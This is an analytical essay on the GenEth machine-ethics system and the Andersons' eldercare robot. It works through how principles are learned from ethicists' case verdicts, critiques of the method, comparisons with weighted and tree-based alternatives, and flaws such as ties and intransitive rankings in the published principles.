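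A principle's completeness and consistency are therefore no evidence that its features are the right ones. GenEth makes bad features harder to hide, because the ethicist has to confirm each one as a duty, and many prejudices would look absurd when written as a duty to maximize or minimize something. Introducing autonomy in the medication session also made the ethicist reconsider an earlier case. A feature that matters in only one case is at least suspicious, and users can delete redundant features. All these checks depend on someone noticing the problem and caring about it.

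The Andersons' main safeguard is agreement among ethicists. Liao and colleagues require much more than agreement on the verdict. The ethicists must also agree on the relevant features and on the relative degree to which each action satisfies or violates the duties. Three ethicists might all want the overseer to know about the silent patient, one because of interaction, one because of possible illness and one because he hasn't refused anything. They agree on the verdict but not on the relevant features, so the case fails the stricter test. GenEth can't enforce that test because it has only the scores that the user enters.

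The small-benefit case fails the stricter test once its critics are included. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) deny that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy. On their account, an action violates autonomy when it interferes with someone's plan of action, for example through coercion or injury. The patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but that preference is not a plan of action. They take the judgment to come from a book by Buchanan and Brock, where they found no justification beyond the two writers' expert opinion.

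If Hooker and Kim are right, the ethicist had no good answer when GenEth prompted for a feature that favored not notifying. The verdict would have to change, and the system would report even trivial refusals. But their definition of autonomy seems too narrow to settle the matter. Many adults would resent a machine that reported their small choices to a supervisor, even if the report didn't stop them. That complaint may be about privacy instead of autonomy, in which case the ethicist found a real consideration but gave it the wrong name. The dispute supports the Andersons' 2014 claim that their analyzer reveals whether people disagree about features, degrees or relative weights. Here they disagree about a feature, and GenEth cannot determine who is right.

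Hooker and Kim also argue that the Andersons' scores can't protect individuals from large groups. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this benefits 10,000 other people. To prevent this, they say, the violation of her autonomy would need a score of −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. GenEth doesn't add up scores, so this objection is less serious for it than for a system that does. On an autonomy scale from −2 to +2, a clause could require Δbenefit ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2. An action with an autonomy differential of −4 would then fail the clause, however large its benefit. The medication principle has no such protection, since its benefit clause ignores autonomy. To add it, an ethicist would have to enter a case like the manager's and widen the scale.

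Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) raise a more general objection in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. They call the Andersons' approach one of the better attempts to avoid deriving what ought to be done from facts about what people do or believe. But if the method assumes that experts' intuitions usually match valid ethical principles, nobody can check that assumption without identifying the valid principles independently. Kim and colleagues say the Andersons give no way to do so. With such principles, the machine could use them directly. The method could instead rely on Ross's view that careful people can simply perceive right and wrong, but this gives little help when careful people disagree.

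The objection is fair, but it applies to most of ethics. Philosophers who reject intuitions about cases still need some reason to accept their general principles, and Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy is also open to dispute. The problem is more serious for GenEth because the person who supplies the verdicts also supplies the features that make them consistent. GenEth lets the ethicist change a verdict, in keeping with reflective equilibrium, but both times a contradiction arose in the session, the ethicist kept the verdicts and changed the representation.

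The Andersons defended their method in general terms in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a collection of replies to a broader attack on machine ethics. They call it a valid approach to "teasing out" features and duties from applied ethicists' examples in which the correct action is clear. They also argue that many dilemmas are not matters of life and death, so disagreement about the hardest ones shouldn't discredit the whole field. This is a reasonable defense of starting with easy cases, but it leaves open how to choose between features that fit those cases equally well. That problem applies to the medication session because all of its cases are easy.

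More powerful formal checks would not solve this either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to extract moral dilemmas from four classical works and state two competing duties for each. A logic solver then checks whether a person in that situation could fulfill either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates pass. Passing shows that the two stated duties conflict, but not that either one is a genuine duty.

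Cases from outside the session might be a better restraint on invented features. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth's scenarios as manually generated, and in the medication session the ethicist wrote cases to meet the program's requests. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a medical-ethics adviser whose input parameters came from a set of clinical cases. Its developers still had to decide how to turn beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy into measurable inputs, which the paper calls difficult. For GenEth, a second ethicist could score a set of real refusals using the features from the first session. An invented feature would probably show up quickly, because the second ethicist wouldn't know how to score it.

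## How a principle is learned from the cases

GenEth begins with a principle that is true of every pair of actions and tightens it until it agrees with the ethicist's verdicts. The finished principle must be complete (true of every positive case) and consistent (true of no negative case). The procedure that Anderson and Anderson describe in 2014 has five steps:

1. Reverse each positive case to make its negative case.
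2. Create a clause with every lower bound at its lowest possible value, so that every case satisfies it.
3. Raise the bounds until no negative case satisfies the clause but at least one remaining positive case still does.
4. Set aside the positive cases that satisfy the clause.
5. If any positive cases are left, add another clause with the lowest possible bounds and return to step 3. Otherwise, stop.

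Whenever the ethicist enters a new case, GenEth reruns the whole procedure on all the cases so far. Machine learning researchers call this kind of method separate-and-conquer, because each new rule covers some of the examples and leaves the rest for later rules.

In step 3, raising any of several bounds may exclude the same negative case, and the 2014 paper specifies only that the bounds go up "systematically". In 2006, Anderson and colleagues wrote that their MedEthEx program tended to constrain as few duties as possible, and that other sets of clauses would have covered the same cases. The choice of which bounds to raise can change the verdict on a case that no ethicist has considered.

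### One duty

Anderson and Anderson introduced the method in 2013 with a single duty, which an action can satisfy (+1), violate (−1) or not involve (0). If one action satisfies the duty and the other violates it, the positive case has a differential of 2 and the negative case has a differential of −2. The rule Δd = 2 would separate them, but it could never apply to a new case with any other differential. GenEth therefore starts with the loosest rule and raises the bound:

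- Δd ≥ −2 is true of both cases.
- Δd ≥ −1 is true of the positive case and false of the negative one, so GenEth can stop.
- Δd ≥ 1 is the rule that Anderson and Anderson finally want.

The second rule already gives a sensible answer in one untested case. If the first action satisfies the duty and the second doesn't involve it, the differential is 1 and the first action is preferable. But the rule is also true when the differential is 0, where neither action is better, and when it is −1, where the first action is worse. This is why Anderson and Anderson call verdicts on untested cases provisional. They treat the ties as further negative cases, which raises the bound to 1.

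However, GenEth's usual procedure would not produce that last step. It makes negative cases only by reversing verdicts, and it requires the preferable action to do better on at least one duty, so an ethicist cannot enter a tie. A verdict with a differential of 1 would have a negative case at −1, which a bound of 0 already excludes.

The published medication and driving principles both hold when two actions have identical scores, so "preferable" in these principles means something closer to "at least as good". If a principle holds in both directions, the two actions count as equal.

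### The driving cases, one at a time

With more duties, GenEth may need more clauses. The table shows the principle after each of the first four driving cases.

| After | Principle |
|---|---|
| Case 1 | Δautonomy ≥ −1 |
| Case 2 | (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1 |
| Case 3 | No change |
| Case 4 | Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −3), or Δcollision ≥ 1 |

In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist has listed only collision, lane and autonomy at this point, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). The clause starts with bounds of (−2, −2, −2). The two cases differ only on autonomy, and raising the autonomy bound by one step separates them.

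Case 2, the weaving driver, is (0, 2, −2). Its negative case, (0, −2, 2), satisfies the existing principle, so GenEth also raises the lane bound to −1. The principle's first clause now excludes both negative cases, but it also excludes Case 2, because taking control scores too low on autonomy. GenEth therefore adds a second clause, with its lane bound raised to 1, that accepts Case 2.

Case 3, the hospital run, adds duties concerning speed and imminent harm. The principle already gives the right verdict, since leaving the driver in control is better for autonomy and no worse for lane-keeping.

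The principle gets both the positive and negative cases from Case 4, the hay bale, wrong. It is false of the positive case, (1, 0, −2, 0, 4), and true of the negative one. GenEth needs three clauses to fit all four cases. The third is about collision, which is an odd choice because taking control in Case 4 is only one degree better on collision but four degrees better on harm to people. A clause requiring Δharm ≥ 1 would have covered the positive case and excluded every negative one.

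This choice would have mattered if the session had stopped there. In Case 6, the driver is about to hit a person and hasn't braked. The differentials for taking control are (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), which satisfy none of the three clauses, while those for leaving the driver in control are (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which satisfy the second. The principle learned from four cases would therefore leave the driver in control, as it would in Case 5, where the driver is speeding for no apparent reason. The ethicist's verdicts on these cases corrected both mistakes.

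### The principle from all six cases

Anderson and Anderson give the following five clauses as the result of all six cases. The last column shows which cases satisfy each clause.

| Clause | Condition | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Δlane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Δcollision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Δharm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| 5 | Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 1 |

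None of the six negative cases satisfies any clause, so the principle is complete and consistent. However, the paper's text wrongly matches Case 1 to the fourth clause and Case 5 to the fifth. Case 1's speed differential of 0 is too low for the fourth clause, and Case 5's autonomy differential of −2 is too low for the fifth. Perhaps the program's graph numbered the clauses in a different order from the printed list. The error doesn't affect any verdict, but it could mislead anyone tracing a clause back to its supporting case.

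The second clause is unnecessary because the only case that satisfies it, Case 4, also satisfies the third clause. Case 4 is itself redundant once the ethicist has entered Case 6. Its differentials, (1, 0, −2, 0, 4), are at least as high on every duty as those of Case 6, (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), so any clause that covers Case 6 also covers Case 4.

An unnecessary clause can still affect new verdicts. Under the second clause, an action is preferable if it is one degree better on collision, even if it is four degrees worse on harm to people, a trade-off that none of the six verdicts requires.

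The other bounds are partly arbitrary too. The speed bound in the fifth clause could be −3 instead of −1 without covering any negative case. Anderson and Anderson say that GenEth looks for a "most general specification", and by that standard the printed bound is too strict. The fourth clause could also be Δspeed ≥ 3, with no condition on harm. A principle with both changes would still be complete and consistent.

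The two versions give different results for a driver who is only slightly over the limit. Suppose taking control scores 1 on speed and leaving the driver alone scores −1, with nothing else at stake except autonomy. The differentials for taking control are (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). These satisfy the fourth clause of the printed version, and the reversed differentials satisfy no clause, so the car should take over. Under the altered principle, a speed differential of 2 is too low to justify taking control, while leaving the driver alone satisfies the fifth clause, so the car should do nothing.

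The six verdicts don't determine which principle is right, because the only driver speeding without an excuse is far over the limit. In the medication session, by contrast, the ethicist gave opposite verdicts for a small benefit and a considerable one, which showed roughly where the threshold should be.

### How far the principle goes beyond its cases

Anderson and colleagues distinguish two ways a clause can cover new cases. The first is common sense. If a case is positive, so is any case whose differentials are all at least as high. The second, which they call "somewhat speculative", extends a clause to lower differentials because no negative case has turned up there yet. They defend this as in the spirit of reflective equilibrium, since a later case can always force a revision.

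In MedEthEx, the project's ethicist agreed with the result of the speculation. One training case had differentials of 2 on nonmaleficence, 2 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy. The clause learned from it required at least 1 on nonmaleficence and at least −2 on autonomy, with no condition on beneficence. It therefore also covered a patient whose refusal was less than fully autonomous and who would suffer some harm without the treatment but lose no other benefit. However, the dilemma had only 18 possible cases, and the program was trained on four of them.

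The driving dilemma is much larger, with 18,225 possible combinations of differentials. Its five-clause principle accepts 15,610 of them. Of those, 1,645 are at least as high on every duty as one of the six positive cases. The rest, almost nine-tenths of the combinations the principle accepts, are speculative in this sense.

The principle also accepts too many combinations to be a strict ranking. Apart from the combination in which every differential is zero, each combination has a mirror image with the actions reversed. A principle that always put one action above the other would be true of 9,112 combinations, one from each mirrored pair. This principle is true in both directions for 12,995 combinations, 71 percent of the total. Many of these would never come up on a road, but the share is also 71 percent among combinations in which the actions differ by two degrees on autonomy, as they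 always do in this dilemma.

Some of these ties are hard to accept. Suppose a driver edges over the lane line to avoid a cyclist, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control would be one degree better on lane-keeping and four degrees worse on imminent harm, the largest difference the scale allows. Taking control satisfies the first clause, because any improvement in lane-keeping is enough. Leaving the driver in control satisfies the third clause, because any improvement on harm is enough. The principle is therefore true in both directions and treats the two actions as equal.

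The principle's first clause makes an action preferable if it improves lane-keeping even slightly, regardless of the effect on anyone's safety. This is far stronger than Anderson and Anderson's partial paraphrase that "staying in one's lane is important". The clause is this strong because none of the six cases has a conflict between lane-keeping and preventing harm, so GenEth never had to raise the harm bound above its minimum.

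If the ethicist entered the cyclist example with the obvious verdict, GenEth would have to tighten the first clause. It could add the condition Δharm ≥ −3 or raise the lane bound to 2. Raising the bound would leave the same tie for a driver who swerves two degrees out of lane, so the ethicist might need to enter that case too.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases doesn't cover everything one would expect of an assisted-driving system, and they expect more cases to refine it. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a tie between actions is ambiguous. The ethicist may have judged the actions equally good, or nobody may have compared them. The principle represents both situations the same way, and a robot using it would treat either action as acceptable.

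A program could separate the two fairly easily. Anderson and colleagues chose a logical representation in 2006 partly because it lets a computer check automatically whether a principle is consistent across all cases. A computer can compare all 18,225 combinations with their mirror images almost instantly. If GenEth listed the ones that are true in both directions, starting with the largest differences in harm, an ethicist would quickly find the cyclist's case.

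### Whether fixed weights would have been enough

The Andersons chose to learn clauses mainly because they believe fixed weights can't represent how duties interact. The 2014 paper reports that they had already proved this formally, and cites Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), *MedEthEx*, for the proof. *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, also published in 2006, asserts the same conclusion without proof.

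The four MedEthEx training cases rule out fixed weights, but only if all four verdicts are correct, each duty keeps the same weight in every case, and the scores are correct as given.

The third premise is the weak one, because weights can reproduce all 18 verdicts if accepting a fully autonomous refusal is given a high enough score. GenEth doesn't assume a scale in advance, so the result doesn't automatically apply to it.

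GenEth's own driving example doesn't require a non-linear rule either. Give collision a weight of 1, lane-keeping 2, autonomy 1, speed 1 and harm 2. Multiplying each differential by its weight and adding the results should give a positive total for every positive case, and it does:

| Case | Weighted total for the preferable action |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1 × 2) = 2 |
| 2 | (2 × 2) − (1 × 2) = 2 |
| 3 | (1 × 2) − (1 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 4 |
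| 4 | (1 × 1) − (1 × 2) + (2 × 4) = 7 |
| 5 | −(1 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 2 |
| 6 | −(1 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 2 |

Weights can also fit the verdicts in the four medication cases. Weights of 4 for harm, 2 for benefit, 3 for autonomy and 2 for interaction give every preferable action a total of 2. Weights can therefore fit the verdicts in both published GenEth sessions.

The weights also handle the cyclist better. Taking control would be one degree better on lane-keeping, two degrees worse on autonomy and four degrees worse on harm, for a total of 2 − 2 − 8 = −8, so the car should leave the driver in control. Weights avoid the absurd tie because they always compare how much is at stake on each side, while a clause can ignore a duty. They also guarantee a consistent ranking of three or more actions, which a set of clauses does not.

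But weights have the same problem with missing evidence. All six driving verdicts still come out right if the weight on speed is 0.75 or 2 instead of 1. For the driver slightly over the limit, a speed weight of 0.75 gives taking control a total of −0.5, which favors leaving the driver alone. A weight of 1 gives a total of 0, which makes the actions equal, and a weight of 2 gives a total of 2, which favors taking control. A program that learned one set of weights would give a definite answer in most cases, without showing that other weights fit the ethicist's verdicts equally well.

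Clauses still have advantages over weights. An ethicist can read "take control if this prevents harm" and object to it, but would find it harder to judge whether lane-keeping should count exactly twice as much as autonomy. Clauses can also set limits directly, such as a rule that no benefit justifies more than a certain violation of autonomy. These advantages concern presentation and moral psychology, so they hold even if weights can also fit the cases.

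Neither method can represent certain interactions. For example, if both actions in an emergency are equally dangerous, neither weights nor clauses can make the driver's autonomy matter less because of that danger, since it cancels out of the differentials before learning begins.

### Support vector machines and decision trees

Anderson and Anderson also compare ILP with two other learning methods. One is the support vector machine, which separates positive from negative examples with a boundary. They accept that the boundary can be curved to handle non-linear data, but object that the resulting model explains almost nothing. Other programs can extract rules from such a model, but the rules may overlap or leave gaps, or the extraction may require holding back some of the training cases.

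The last point is a strong objection when there are only six cases. The worry about overlap is less convincing, because GenEth's own clauses overlap (Case 4 satisfies two of them). The complaint about explanation applies mainly to curved boundaries, because a support vector machine restricted to a flat one produces one weight per duty. A flat boundary exists for the driving cases.

A decision tree reaches a verdict through a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Anderson and Anderson say that a rule taken from a tree trained on the driving cases is less clear and covers fewer untested examples than GenEth's principle, but they don't print the tree.

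Wider coverage is a doubtful advantage here. The five-clause principle covers so many untested combinations partly because it accepts the same pair of actions in both orders. A rule that accepted only one order would cover fewer.

A tree can also be easy to understand. One that fits all six driving verdicts picks the action that does better on harm and breaks ties by lane-keeping, then speed, then autonomy. It protects the cyclist and never ranks two actions above each other. It would not be enough for a real car, because it leaves out collisions and lets the smallest difference in harm override everything else.

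### What ILP contributes

ILP is known for learning rules about relations between things, which a fixed list of numbers can't represent. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing it. Nobody knew what properties the relationships between duties would have, including whether they were transitive, so a rich language seemed safer. The team also wanted to be able to add common-sense background knowledge about duties.

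GenEth uses little of the expressive power of inductive logic programming (ILP). Its clauses contain only lower bounds on numbers, and Anderson and Anderson say in 2014 that the domain doesn't seem to need predicate logic, the richer language that sets ILP apart. Simpler rule learners also use separate-and-conquer and could produce clauses of the same form. It would therefore be more useful to compare GenEth with those learners, or to compare different ways of choosing which bound to raise.

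The Andersons' claim that ILP suits fields with few examples also needs qualifying. ILP can produce a readable rule from six cases, which is valuable when each case requires agreement among ethicists. But six cases may not be enough to settle every clause of the rule, and a clause looks equally definite whether or not a verdict supports it.

Later work on company codes of ethics combines ILP with answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can represent rules with exceptions, to monitor employees for violations. Such codes are hard to apply because they use open-textured terms, whose meaning depends on the situation, and provide no procedure for applying them. The program checks whether conduct breaches an existing rule, whereas GenEth finds a rule for ranking two actions. Exceptions would be useful in GenEth too, because an ethicist could then state directly that a car should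 correct a driver's lane position unless doing so endangers someone, instead of waiting for enough cases to raise the relevant bound.

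## How a robot chooses its next action by the principle

A principle compares two actions at a time, but a robot usually has more than two available, and it has to choose again whenever its circumstances change. Case-supported principle-based behavior (CPB) handles this with a cycle that the robot repeats for as long as it runs:

1. The robot combines its sensor data with information that people entered beforehand, such as a doctor's orders, and reduces both to a list of true-or-false perceptions.
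2. A decision tree uses the perceptions to score every available action on every duty. The resulting table is the action matrix.
3. A sorting routine puts the actions in order, using the principle to compare them in pairs.
4. The robot performs the action at the top of the list. If several actions are equally good, it can take any of them.

The Andersons later called such a machine a value-driven agent. It keeps the same principle throughout the cycle, so it does not learn ethics while it runs. Its behavior changes only because new perceptions change the scores.

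### Ranking actions instead of forbidding them

Anderson and Anderson hold that even a machine's most basic choices have an ethical side. For example, staying fully awake rather than sleeping uses more energy and shortens the machine's life. The list of actions to rank therefore includes any action likely to have a non-trivial ethical impact on the machine, its user or its surroundings, such as charging the battery.

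Many other designs let one part of the robot choose an action and give another part the power to veto it. In some military robot research, for instance, an "ethical governor" restricts what the robot may do. A veto doesn't determine which of the remaining actions is best, and a robot that did nothing all day could pass every check while a patient went without medication.

Vetoes also work badly when every option has a drawback. In all three published action matrices for the Andersons' eldercare robot, each of the robot's six actions violates at least one duty, so a ban on violating duties would rule out every action.

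Ranking has the opposite weakness because the principle uses only the differences between actions. It can identify the best available action but not whether that action is good enough. If every action would seriously harm the patient, the robot would still perform the least bad one. This matters less if the options include a safe fallback, such as calling a person. Designers could also veto the worst actions first and then rank the rest.

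### The eldercare robot

The most developed value-driven agent is an eldercare robot that the Andersons built with Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. According to the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*, Berenz had already put their earlier eldercare program on the Nao, a robot that sold for about $9,000. The Andersons called the result the world's first ethical robot.

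The later robot has six possible actions:

- Charge its battery when it is low.
- Remind the patient to take a medication, and fetch it.
- Engage a patient who has not moved for a certain time.
- Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, if the patient refuses the medication or doesn't respond to being engaged.
- Notify the overseer, if the warning brings no positive response.
- Go to a position where it can seek tasks, if it has nothing else to do.

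The robot chooses among its actions using ten perceptions. Two concern the battery (low, fully charged), three concern medication (time for a reminder, already reminded, refused), and three describe contact with the patient (persistently immobile, engaged, no interaction). The other two are whether the robot has given a warning and whether the patient has ignored it.

The project's ethicist used GenEth to develop the robot's seven duties: to honor commitments, maintain readiness, minimize harm to the patient, maximize good to the patient, minimize non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. Readiness is the only duty that directly concerns the robot's own state, and it lets the robot rank charging among its possible actions.

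In Anderson and colleagues' 2017 slides, a control program called Playful connects the ethical decision procedure to the Nao's own software. An earlier version used Fractal instead and could make about ten ethical decisions a second. At that rate, the robot can abandon one task for another as soon as the situation changes.

The design ran on both a simulated robot and a physical one, but the abstract of the 2018 paper by Anderson and colleagues, the 2017 slides, and the later account by Liao and colleagues report no trial with patients, nurses or other users. The demonstrations are therefore evidence that the software can select actions and that a physical robot can carry them out. Only a trial with people could show whether the robot recognizes a mumbled refusal, or how a resident feels about a machine that threatens to report him.

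### A patient refuses a drug

Liao and colleagues work through one situation in full. It is time for a medication, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is fully charged. The other six perceptions are false. The decision tree produces this action matrix, in which a higher number is better for every duty:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
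|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's principle has ten clauses. Each row below lists the minimum differentials for one clause, and a dash marks a minimum of −4, which excludes nothing.

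| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | – | – | −2 | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | – | – | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | – | 1 | −2 | – | – | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | – | – | 0 |
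| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | – | 1 | −1 | – | – | −1 |

Subtracting the scores for seeking a task from those for warning gives the differentials (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0), from top to bottom. Warning is two degrees better on harm, two degrees worse on good and one degree worse on autonomy. These differentials satisfy clause 7, which requires only a one-degree improvement on harm and sets no limit on the loss of autonomy. The reversed differentials satisfy no clause, so warning is strictly preferable.

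Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, where warning is one degree better. Clause 5 accepts warning over notifying, and no clause accepts the reverse. The full order, from best to worst, is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. Checking all 15 pairs in both directions confirms it, with no ties. (Liao and colleagues cite clause 8 as one reason for ranking charging above engaging, but that clause requires an improvement on commitments and the two actions are equal there. Clause 5 is enough for the ranking.)

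The 2017 slides show a matrix for what appears to be an earlier moment, when the reminder is due. Reminding scores 1 on commitments, every other action scores −1, and no action affects harm. Clause 8 of the ten-clause principle ranks reminding above each of the other five actions, and the slides also mark reminding as preferable. Once the patient has refused, reminding drops to −1 on commitments and falls to the bottom of the list, which stops the robot from repeating the reminder.

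The physical robot treats its perceptions as facts. Liao and colleagues consider conflicting perceptions, using the example of a robot whose sensors report that its battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. They add rules under which a low reading always cancels a full one, but a full reading cancels a low one only if the battery is normal. The robot then concludes that its battery is low and scores its actions again, with the patient still refusing the drug.

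In the new matrix, charging rises from 1 to 2 on readiness, while reminding and engaging fall from −1 to −2. Warning still ranks first because clause 7 lets a benefit on harm outweigh any loss of readiness. One comparison changes, although Liao and colleagues state that they all hold as before. Charging is now three degrees better than seeking a task on readiness and two degrees worse on good. This exactly meets the minimum in clause 9, which therefore accepts charging over seeking a task. Clause 4 still accepts the reverse, so the principle treats the two actions as equal.

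If nothing more urgent were going on, a robot with these scores and a nearly flat battery could seek a task instead of charging. This may be because seeking a task stays at −1 on readiness in the new matrix, while reminding and engaging fall to −2. If seeking a task also fell to −2, it would be four degrees worse than charging and would no longer satisfy clause 4, so charging alone would rank first. The −1 could be a misprint or a mistake by the decision tree, and the principle cannot detect either error.

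### The ethical judgments in the decision tree

The scores that the principle ranks come from the decision tree, which a program derived from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. Each example pairs a situation with its full action matrix, which contains 42 scores. Ten true-or-false perceptions allow 1,024 situations, although some are impossible. The tree supplies scores for the situations that the ethicist didn't score.

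The scores can matter as much as the principle. In the case of the refused drug, warning and notifying both score 1 on harm. Someone could reasonably object that a warning prevents harm only if the patient gives in, while notifying brings a person who can help. If the ethicist had scored warning 0 on harm for this reason, notifying would be one degree better on harm and one degree worse on autonomy. That would satisfy clause 7, so the robot would report the patient immediately, even though the principle and all the cases behind it were unchanged.

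The decision tree also contains the robot's escalation from reminding to warning to notifying. With the scores above, warning always ranks above notifying, so a robot that kept getting those scores would warn the patient forever. The robot can notify the overseer only if the tree changes the scores after the patient ignores a warning. An ethicist who approved the principle would not have approved, or even seen, the point at which the robot stops talking to the patient and reports him.

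Some of the scores are hard to interpret as ethical assessments. In all three published matrices, seeking a task scores 1 on doing good to the patient and the other five actions score −1. Reminding a patient to take his medication therefore counts as violating a duty to do him good, which is odd. Perhaps the −1 reflects a lost opportunity, since a robot that is busy with one task can't look for others. The ethicist may also have chosen numbers that would produce sensible behavior. That would be a practical way to program a robot, but the scores would then be derived from the desired ranking and so wouldn't support it.

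The perceptions also limit the scores. "Refused medication" is either true or false, and no other perception describes what the medication does or why the patient refused it. A tree with only these ten inputs must produce the same scores for a missed vitamin and a missed heart drug, yet the medication session with GenEth depended on this distinction. The earlier Nao reminder could better distinguish such cases because an overseer told it how much harm a missed dose could do.

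Adding perceptions would fix this, and Liao and colleagues expect the list to grow as the robot becomes more sophisticated. But each new perception doubles the number of possible situations, and the ethicist has to supply enough examples for the tree to score those situations properly.

The division of labor also weakens the claim that the robot acts on a consensus of ethicists. The Andersons require ethicists to agree on the cases behind the principle, but the examples behind the tree come from one ethicist. A sound principle can limit the damage from a bad score only if the error is too small to satisfy a different clause, and in the warning example, an error of one degree was enough to satisfy one.

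Reviewing the tree would not be very hard. A computer could run every possible situation through the whole cycle and list the highest-ranked action for each. Several ethicists could then check the list for choices they reject, without judging whether a warning should score 0 or 1 on harm. This would test the principle and the tree together, as a patient would encounter them.

### Whether the principle puts actions in order

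Sorting works only if the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation that divides the actions into groups ranked by preference, with all the actions within a group equal, although their own driving principle doesn't define such a relation.

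Take three actions that differ only in how well they keep the car in its lane. Drifting scores −1, staying near the line scores 0 and keeping to the center scores 1. One clause of the driving principle accepts an action that is up to one degree worse on lane-keeping, as long as it is not much worse on autonomy, speed or harm. The comparisons come out as follows:

| First action | Second action | Lane differential | Does the principle accept the first over the second? |
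|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Near the line | −1 | Yes |
| Near the line | Center | −1 | Yes |
| Drifting | Center | −2 | No |

All three comparisons are true in the opposite direction, because better lane-keeping always satisfies the principle. So drifting and staying near the line count as equal, and so do staying near the line and keeping to the center, but keeping to the center is strictly better than drifting. No division into groups can represent this, because staying near the line would have to be in the same group as both drifting and keeping to the center.

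The effect on the robot depends on how it sorts. Sorting routines save time by assuming transitivity instead of comparing every pair. Suppose a routine starts with drifting, near the line and center, in that order, and swaps two neighbors only if the second is strictly better. It swaps neither pair, so drifting stays at the top and the car drifts, even though the principle ranks drifting below keeping to the center. If the list had started in the reverse order, the car would have kept to the center.

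This shows that the form of a principle doesn't guarantee transitivity, and the eldercare principle isn't transitive either. Clause 5 accepts an action that is one degree worse on readiness, but no clause accepts an action that is two degrees worse on readiness and equal on everything else. Three actions that differ only in readiness, with scores of −1, 0 and 1, therefore reproduce the lane-keeping example.

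In both of these examples, one action is worse in one respect and no better in any other, so there is no reason to choose it, even if ignoring small differences is sensible, as a defender could say. People do often treat two options as equal when they can barely tell them apart, and a chain of such options can end somewhere clearly worse. But the principle accepts the worse action here only because GenEth stops raising a bound as soon as it has excluded the ethicist's negative cases. If GenEth also treated exact ties as negative cases, as the Andersons did in their one-duty example, this particular problem would go away.

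The eldercare principle has a more serious fault that ties don't explain. Suppose a robot can look for tasks, wait where it is, or charge, and the three actions differ only on readiness and good to the patient:

| Action | Readiness | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Look for tasks | −2 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Charge | 2 | −1 |

Looking for tasks ranks above waiting under clause 4 because it is two degrees worse on readiness and one degree better on good. Waiting ranks above charging under the same clause, with the same differences. Charging ranks above looking for tasks under clause 9 because it is four degrees better on readiness and two degrees worse on good. None of these preferences holds in reverse, so they are strict and form a cycle.

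A sorting routine that compares only adjacent actions would accept three different orders as already sorted, each with a different action first. The robot's choice would then depend on the order in which a programmer happened to list its actions.

This circle doesn't occur in any of the published matrices, but it could plausibly arise. In the low-battery matrix, charging already has the readiness and good scores shown here. Seeking a task would have them too if its readiness fell to −2 along with that of reminding and engaging. The only missing action is waiting, which isn't one of the robot's six. A designer who added it as a harmless default could create the circle without changing the principle.

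The eldercare principle can also fail to rank two actions. Suppose a medication reminder is due and the patient has been motionless for a long time. Reminding scores 1 on commitments and engaging scores −1, as in the 2017 matrix, but engaging does better on preventing immobility, and the two actions are equal on harm. Engaging is not preferable to reminding, because no clause allows an action to be two degrees worse on commitments. Reminding is not preferable to engaging either, because the only clause that allows a worse score on immobility, clause 10, requires an improvement on harm.

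Liao and colleagues cover the case where each of two actions is preferable to the other, and conclude that there is no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. They don't discuss the case where neither action is preferable. A sorting routine would probably leave such a pair in its original order, so whether the robot mentions the pills or checks on a patient who may have collapsed would depend on which action happened to be listed first. The driving principle has no such gaps, because in every pair of actions it counts at least one as preferable to the other.

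These faults also affect the formal work on the robot. Liao and colleagues prove that their method of argument can justify exactly the actions that can come first in the sorted list. The proof assumes that the first action is at least as good as every other, which is guaranteed only if the principle is transitive.

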